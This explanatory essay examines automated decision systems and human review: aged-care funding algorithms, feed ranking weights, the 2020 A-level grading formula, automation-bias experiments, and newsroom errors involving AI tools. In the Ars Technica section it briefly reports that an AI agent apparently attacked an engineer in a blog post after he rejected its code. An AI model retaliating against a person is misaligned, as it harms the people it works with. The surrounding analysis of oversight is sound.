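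HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has since called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. After more than a year, the complaints have led to reviews, a published description of the algorithm and a promised escalation route, but the person who meets the applicant still can't change the funding level.

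### A ranking made from weights

Nobody needs to forbid an override when no one looks at the individual case. Social media feeds, many news home pages, and music and video recommendations work this way. The software estimates how likely a particular user is to respond to each item in various ways, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(stay and read) + …

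Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a number the company chooses. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the page. Companies usually add further rules, for example to stop one author from filling the screen.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published weights from its ranking formula. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, and a report to the moderators for −369. Opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes counted for 10. The company originally set the weights so that rare and common responses would contribute roughly equally to the average score, so the differences are less extreme than they look. According to its documentation, staff had since adjusted the weights periodically to improve the platform's own metrics.

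Suppose the software ranks three posts for one user. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores include only likes, replies and two-minute stays. The first score uses Twitter's published weights, and the second lowers the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 1.

| Post | Like | Reply | Stay | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's baby photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.520 | 0.270 |
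| Angry political post | 5% | 10% | 3% | 1.675 | 0.425 |
| Report on the council's budget | 4% | 1% | 12% | 1.355 | 1.230 |

The angry post comes first with Twitter's weights, but drops to second, behind the budget report, with the lower weight for replies. The posts and the predictions about the user are the same in both cases. If the software gave the angry post even a 0.1% chance of being reported, Twitter's weights would take 0.369 off its score and put it below the budget report.

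A company makes an editorial decision when it sets the weights in its ranking formula, because it is deciding how much to value a reply compared with two minutes of reading. It might object that the ranking reflects what each user is likely to do, but that is true only of the probabilities, and data about the user cannot determine the weights. An editor who puts a quarrel above the council's budget makes the same kind of judgement about one page, while the person who sets the weights makes it for millions of pages without seeing any of them.

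One weight in a ranking formula can affect how much misinformation people see. *Five points for anger, one for a “like”* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), an investigation in The Washington Post, found that from 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site did not fall.

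Users can mute an author or, on some services, switch to a feed in date order. A local newspaper can do much less when its budget report is ranked low, because no one rejected the report and there is no decision to appeal. Its editor may not even know that a weight, rather than bored readers, caused the low ranking. In January 2026 X published newer code that uses the same kind of weighted sum with more kinds of response, but left out the weights. An outsider could read how the software combines its predictions but could not work out which post would come first.

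### A formula fitted to past results

The formula used to set A-level grades in 2020 contained the same kind of hidden choice, and it gave each pupil a single, final result. A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18, and universities make offers conditional on applicants' grades. When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled the exams. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of previous years as far as possible.

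Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous. For larger classes it therefore set them aside, kept the ranking, and calculated how many pupils in each class should get each grade. In simplified notation, the formula was:

P = C + r × (q − p)

P is the share of this year's class that receives a given grade. C is the share that received it in the same subject at the same school over the previous three years. Ofqual used national data to predict this share from pupils' earlier exam results, which gave q for this year's class and p for the school's earlier classes. The difference between q and p adjusts P for how much stronger or weaker this year's pupils are than their predecessors. Ofqual could match only some pupils to their earlier exam results, and r is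 the share it could match.

In an invented class of 20, suppose that 10% of the school's past pupils got an A in the subject. This year's pupils have slightly better earlier results, so q − p is 5 percentage points, and r is 1. Ignoring Ofqual's national adjustment, P is then 15%, which allows three A grades. If the teacher thinks six pupils deserve an A, those ranked fourth, fifth and sixth get a B. The fourth pupil might be brilliant, but nothing she had written in class could earn her an A, because the results of older pupils at her school had effectively limited the number of A grades.

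The formula also treated small classes differently, because a few past results are a poor basis for a prediction. In classes of about five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone, and in classes of up to about 15 it gave them some weight. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so this reasonable statistical precaution helped them, although nobody had written a rule to favour them. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

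Pupils received their results on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered about 280,000 of the teachers' grades, or 39.1%, with 35.6% lowered by one grade and 3.5% by two or more. Pupils protested outside the education department, and members of the governing party joined the criticism. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August Williamson and Ofqual abandoned the formula, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

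The A-level formula was reversed in four days, while Australians who objected to the aged care tool were still waiting for an override after a year. The number of people harmed partly explains the difference, and so does the timing. Pupils across England received their results on the same morning and could compare them with friends' results that day. Older Australians receive their classifications one at a time, at home, and many of them are ill when they do.

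A pupil who got a C could also find out that her teacher had put her down for an A, so she could see the formula's effect on her. An older person has only one official figure, though the assessor may privately think it is too low. Ofqual also already had a complete set of replacement grades. Switching to them created trouble for universities, which had already filled many places, but the government did not have to pay more for each pupil every year. Raising an older person's funding by one level costs at least A$5,300 a year, and the department has stressed that aged care funding is limited.

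Everyone could also identify the minister who had the power to reverse the result. But while Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his post, Williamson stayed for another year. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. The algorithm had done roughly what his government asked for, so he was blaming the computer in the way Nissenbaum criticises.

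The reversal also failed to produce accurate grades. The share of A and A* grades in England rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which suggests Ofqual was right to expect teachers to grade generously. Pupils got a remedy because the public refused to accept the formula's results, and no one had to show which of the 280,000 lower grades were wrong.

### How advice hardens

Ofqual planned from the start for its formula to set grades. In many other organisations, staff are at first free to ignore the software's advice, but it gradually becomes binding through changes that look like ordinary administration.

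A score often starts to become the decision through a default. If the software fills in "refuse" and the case closes unless a clerk acts, a busy clerk refuses by doing nothing. Managers may reasonably want to encourage clerks to accept the software's answer, because letting them override it freely can bring back the inconsistency the software was supposed to remove. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, judges in Kentucky departed from a recommended default of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

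Managers may set a target for how often staff agree with the software. Suppose a clerk handles 200 cases a month and the software gets 16 of them (8%) wrong. If her target is 95% agreement, she can disagree only ten times, so she has to approve six wrong results even if she spots every error. Her manager can then cite the 95% agreement rate as evidence that the software is accurate.

Paperwork has a similar effect even where there is no target. A clerk may need only one click to accept a result, but a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it. Requiring reasons is sensible, but requiring them only for rejections makes it easier to agree with the software whether or not it is right. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category, but AlgorithmWatch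 (2019) reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. The clerks cited lack of time, fear of repercussions from their supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

Finally, an organisation can lose the people who could tell that a result was wrong. Once the job consists of entering answers, experienced staff leave or cost too much to replace, and those who remain get less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described how automation removes the everyday work that maintains operators' skills but still relies on those skills when something unusual happens. An organisation whose own choices have left it with inexperienced staff then has a better reason to forbid overrides than it had at the beginning.

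If Parliament restores the override for Australia's aged care assessors, some of them may not be qualified to use it. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman found that the department had not verified whether all its assessors had the clinical qualifications their work requires.

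## Why human reviewers approve what the system proposes

The Australian department forbade its assessors to change a funding level. Other organisations allow overrides, but their staff rarely make them. The Polish clerks changed fewer than one category in 100. A clerk may approve nearly everything because she has no time to check, or because she believes, perhaps correctly, that the software is right more often than she is. Or she may approve a result despite having evidence in front of her that it is wrong, which is automation bias. We can't tell from the number of overrides which explanation is true, and each calls for a different remedy; training, for example, does little for a clerk who has ten seconds per case.

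### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a benefits clerk can stop a payment because the software wrongly marked the claimant as a fraud. Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as an underpayment in a file that the software passed as normal.

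Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people on a simulated flight task, with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. During the flights, 100 events required the student to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

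Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each mistake by checking the instruments. About 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can stop checking a machine without thinking very highly of it.

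### When following the machine makes sense

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that people without the aid did better, which in Skitka's report is true of the events the aid missed. A student busy with the joystick could reasonably have relied on the aid to save attention, but it was much less reasonable to follow an instruction that a gauge on the same screen contradicted.

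Office workers rarely have a dependable way to check the software's output. A clerk often sees the same incomplete file that the software used, and her hunch may be less reliable than its score. To show automation bias, researchers therefore need cases in which the available evidence contradicts the output. They should ideally also check whether people would have followed the same advice from a human.

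Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to test whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, or in the next two, with another 904 people and then 1,345 civil servants.

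The second experiment revealed a different problem, which the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer who does this corrects the software's mistakes about some people but not similar mistakes about others. Albright found a related pattern among the Kentucky judges.

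The civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. The participants had no queue of files and no supervisor who expected them to agree with the software. The results are good evidence that people do not follow a prediction merely because a computer made it, but much weaker evidence of how a clerk would behave with 200 cases a month and a target for agreeing with the software.

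### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments on doctors have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

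Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures measure how people respond to what they think is AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

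Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The first group chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so we don't know how well they would have done alone. A doctor who ignored the bad advice but found the case too hard would also have lowered the second group's average. The gap therefore reflects both the harm done by wrong advice and the loss of useful advice.

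Doctors can also make too little use of good advice, an example of what Dietvorst and colleagues called algorithm aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A reviewer can therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, and she adds value only if she can tell the two apart.

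*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying the chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake by the chatbot.

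### When review adds errors

Even careful reviewers can make the results worse, because they can overturn correct outputs. In an invented example, a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong, which is 400 errors. Reviewers examine every case and correct 30% of the errors, so 280 remain. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct outputs, which adds 192 errors. The total is now 472, which is 72 more than without the review.

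Review reduces the number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and w is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. With a 4% error rate, there are 24 correct outputs for each wrong one, so c has to be more than 24 times w for review to reduce the number of errors. In the example, c is only 15 times w. Reviewers would have to catch more than 48% of the errors, or wrongly overturn fewer than 1.25% of the correct outputs.

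The same reviewers can improve a poor system and damage a good one:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but the table uses the same share throughout. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The experiment involved no automated aid, but someone reviewing reliable software is also looking for something she seldom finds, and may miss a larger share of errors as the software improves.

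Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. In the 4% example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewers corrected did more than 1.6 times as much harm as each one they added. That could easily be true if reviewers mostly restored benefits to people who needed them and occasionally paid someone too much. An organisation could make this more likely by letting them reverse refusals but not approvals.

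An organisation can't tell from its override rate alone whether review helps. The reviewers in the example changed 312 decisions, or about 3%, which would have left 88 errors if every change was right and 712 if every change was wrong. To measure c and w, someone has to carefully decide a random sample of cases again, including cases the reviewers approved. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 of the system's errors, so an estimated catch rate of 30% could be off by 14 percentage points.

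### Review at 1.2 seconds a case

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to check claims. The software compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and company doctors signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit a batch of 50 in about ten seconds.

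At 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone weigh the evidence in it, so we don't need automation bias to explain why they agreed with the software. Their catch rate in the inequality must have been close to zero.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it ran after patients had been treated. This is a fair point about the software, and a simple list may produce few errors, but Cigna didn't explain what the doctors' signatures added. After the report, a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents and customers in California sued. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed.

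### Reviewers who can't keep up

Reviewers can also have less time for each case because software produces more work for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another engineer normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

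By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

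The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. Silent approvals therefore rose from a little over half of human-reviewed changes to roughly 70%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before.

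Lack of time explains this pattern better than automation bias does. When He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to receive human review, and after the target was in place they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers had limited attention and spread it over more work, but they do not seem to have trusted the AI's code more than their colleagues'.

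Less human review did not visibly damage the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, and that the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people had caught before, or human comments may seldom have prevented serious failures.

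These findings are evidence against the assumption that less human review always means more errors, but they are hard to extend to decisions about people. A change that breaks a program often causes a failure that somebody in the company notices and can undo. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's care, the patient may pay the bill, and the insurer may never notice the error.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A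 few prolific contributors may have caused the gap.

Review can work well when staff have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the doctors at Cigna, they considered each report for themselves and had the caller's account as well as the score.

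### What improves review

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them answer before seeing the AI's answer. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation of the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Organisations may dislike them too, because reviewers who must judge each case independently need almost as much time as they would without the software.

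Training can help if it teaches people about the errors themselves. In a second experiment, Skitka divided 144 students into 48 pairs and 48 people working alone on the flight task. Some students heard only that they could check the aid's instructions, some heard that they must, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who heard only that they could check. Ordering students to check did not reliably help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that requiring a second signature may not prevent mistakes.

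No form of training in that experiment reduced errors of omission, and the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The doctors in Pakistan had also trained for 20 hours before the trial. So an organisation should not treat a training course as proof that its reviewers can catch errors.

Holding people accountable has worked better, at least among students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, but accountability eliminated the difference.

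Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The experiments also differ from the agreement targets described earlier, because the students in the 2000 experiment were accountable for being right, whereas a clerk who must justify every disagreement is accountable for departing from the software.

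Organisations can also plant known errors among the cases. Airport security systems do this when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags and then tell the screener whether she spotted them. This measures the catch rate directly, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. But Wolfe and colleagues later found that people searching for more common targets raised more false alarms. An organisation that plants errors should therefore also measure how often its reviewers overturn correct outputs, since the inequality above depends on both rates.

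Software can warn reviewers about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. These doctors may have judged the advice better themselves, or they may have relied on the ratings, in which case the warnings will fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

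The evidence for giving reviewers fewer cases is mostly indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and the software company's reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as their workload doubled. More time doesn't guarantee good judgement, but reviewers need enough time to read each case. At ten minutes each, 10,000 cases take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. An organisation that bought the software to avoid that expense will be tempted to allow ten seconds per case, reducing the total to about 28 hours.

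## How blame falls on individuals: AI errors in newsrooms

When a reviewer approves a wrong output, she is usually the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the file and anyone can see that she could have caught the mistake. The people who chose the software and decided how many cases she should handle are harder to identify. Newsrooms provide unusually good evidence of who gets blamed, because articles normally carry the journalist's name and editors often publish an explanation when they withdraw one.

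### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks people can end up in this role by accident or on purpose.

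One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus switched to a mode in which its computer no longer prevents a stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became plausible again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

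French investigators found several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of a story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover, but her argument is about how the system divided control and responsibility. Software did most of the flying, which left the two junior pilots with little practice. But US regulations hold the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and certification standards treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so only the pilots could have failed.

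Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, which The New York Times attributed to a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her argument is limited to public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and does not address legal liability.

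A journalist fits the concept only if she had little control over the system and blaming her protected something else. To judge this, we need to know who chose the tool, who set the workload, who checked the article, whom the organisation named and what it changed afterwards.

### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books. CBS News reported that the first ten did not exist. The last five were real, but none was new.

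Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list with AI and failed to check it. He was working for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. Fortune (2025) reported that it was not clear who at King Features was responsible for editing him. The Inquirer's publisher said that her newsroom had played no part in the supplement. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reported a statement by a spokesman for the Sun-Times's owner that nobody there had reviewed the supplement and that the company had not reviewed such inserts in the past. The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop* quoted him as saying that this was mainly because the inserts came from another publisher.

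Readers could not have known any of this, because the cover carried the Sun-Times name and, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out, gave no sign that the section came from outside the paper.

Buscaglia said that he had "no excuses", and King Features dropped him for using AI without disclosing it, which its policy forbade. Elish's concept fits him badly because he chose the tool, could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes and, according to eWeek, had also used AI for his other stories in the supplement. It is fair to blame him for the list, but his carelessness does not explain why nobody at the syndicator or the two newspapers noticed the errors. Defector argued that journalism had a problem with this sort of filler long before AI.

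The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet its own editorial standards and carry a label identifying its source, according to Charlotte Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such cases for the trade magazine Press Gazette. These rules are sensible, and the paper could have adopted them before the scandal. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the paper's chief executive still wrote in an apology that the supplement "wasn't our actual work".

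### Journalists who chose the tool

Blaming an individual looks even fairer in the case of the technology site Ars Technica. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code. The article quoted him as saying things he had never said or written, and Ars retracted it two days later.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, said he had been working in bed with a fever. He had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental AI tool. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Edwards took "full responsibility" and said his co-author was not at fault. He had lost his job by the end of the month, according to Harrison Dupré's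 *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

Edwards chose both tools and has said he should have taken the day off. Harrison Dupré writes that many media executives are pressing staff to find uses for AI, but gives no evidence that anyone at Ars pressed Edwards to use it for this article. Edwards or an editor could have checked the quotations against the blog post in minutes.

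Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, said Edwards's article had broken a written rule against publishing AI-generated material unless Ars labels it and presents it as a demonstration. Ars has since updated its guidelines to forbid journalists from using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that they attribute to a named source. Edwards believed he was using AI to find someone's words, and the rule Fisher cited did not plainly forbid that. The dismissal may still have been fair, because reporters had a duty to check quotations long before AI policies existed. But the new wording suggests that Ars also found a gap in its rules.

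Peter Vandermeersch fits the concept even less well. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis, which later made him its fellow for journalism and society. In March 2026 NRC reported that the journalist Menno van den Bos had found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts on Vandermeersch's blog. Vandermeersch had asked chatbots to summarise reports and then quoted from the summaries. He admitted noticing false quotations in two articles in late 2025 and not correcting them. Mediahuis suspended him.

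Nobody had imposed these tools on Vandermeersch, and he kept quiet after he discovered some of the errors. His case is a reasonable example of accountability working. A newspaper investigated a senior figure at its parent company, and he had to explain himself in public and faced consequences.

His explanation was less satisfactory. He wrote that even he had fallen "into the trap of hallucinations", and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, was one of the people he had misquoted. She replies in *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) that the words could not have been paraphrases, because there were no remarks to paraphrase. She had wasted time trying to find when she might have said the words attributed to her.

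Bell argues that blaming a chatbot involves little accountability. A man who says he fell into a trap sounds like a victim, when he had decided to quote people without reading what they had said. Nissenbaum's complaint about blaming the computer applies here. The reverse happened with Flight 447, which damaged the reputations of the people rather than that of the machine.

Bell also blames publishers for believing too readily that technology companies want to help journalism. She quotes the Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole, who suspects that Vandermeersch became interested in AI as an executive looking for ways to cut jobs and raise profits. Bell's objection to the apology is hard to answer, but O'Toole's theory is a guess about motive. It also explains the errors poorly, because Vandermeersch was writing his own blog and had no staff to cut.

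### A reporter covering two events

A case at the Liberty Times, one of Taiwan's main newspapers, comes closer to Elish's pattern. On 12 April 2026 its reporter Karen Tshuà was covering two campaign events at once. A colleague gave her audio, which she uploaded to an AI tool. She said she had asked the tool only to transcribe it. The output included a made-up confrontation between two politicians, and she filed the story without listening to the recording again.

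Tshuà wrote on Facebook that the error was "entirely my personal failing". The next day the paper acknowledged the error, expressed regret and noted that the reporter had corrected the story and apologised. According to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*, the paper did not mention AI, explain how the mistake had happened or say whether it had any rules on AI tools. Hsu Fu, one of the two politicians, blamed the editors and thought their internal controls must have "completely broken down".

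Tshuà bears some of the blame, because she could have checked the recording. But one reporter cannot attend two events at once, and editors who publish her account of both should ask how she knows what happened. Lingua Sinica does not report who gave her the two assignments or who picked the tool, and without those facts we can't divide the blame properly. Her confession doesn't settle the matter, because an employee has reasons to protect her employer in public, and Edwards wrote that Ars management had told him not to comment until it did.

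The student newspaper el Don handled a similar problem differently. Its *Statement on removal of AI-generated articles* (2026) says that a first-semester reporter used ChatGPT to write text for several articles, against a zero-tolerance policy. The reporter lost the position. The editors did not name the reporter, took "full responsibility and accountability", and promised to try to catch such text before publication. The Liberty Times told its readers much less about a false election story.

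### When the publisher supplies the tool

Elish's concept fits best where a publisher chooses the software and leaves its journalists to catch the errors. The American newspaper chain McClatchy has a "Content Scaling Agent" that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the company tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The reporters who worked on the original story must still check the new version.

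In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used the tool for an article about allegations of sexual assault against a member of Congress. One sentence confused the experiences of different women, and the reporters missed the error when they reviewed the article. The Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that its journalists had reviewed the article "and confirmed it was factual", and that an editor later thought an attribution was unclear.

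Farmer's answer resembles the certification standard for autopilots. If the tool never invents facts and reporters confirm every article, any error must be the reporters' fault. CJR suggests a better explanation, that the tool has added to reporters' work by making them look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. McClatchy had promised that the tool would free up their time for original reporting. The reporters were in a position to take the blame, but they seem to have received little of it, since CJR does not report that the company named or punished anyone.

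Korte, a reporter at the Wisconsin State Journal, described a similar position in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*. Her work computer had an AI program, but she said the newspaper had given her no training or written policy. An employer that provides neither cannot fairly tell a reporter that she should have followed the rules.

### What a byline is for

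With a byline, readers know whom to question, and the writer has a reason to be careful. The byline meets the first of the four tests, finding out who decided, only if the named person did the work. To get an explanation or a correction, readers also need to be able to reach that person or an editor.

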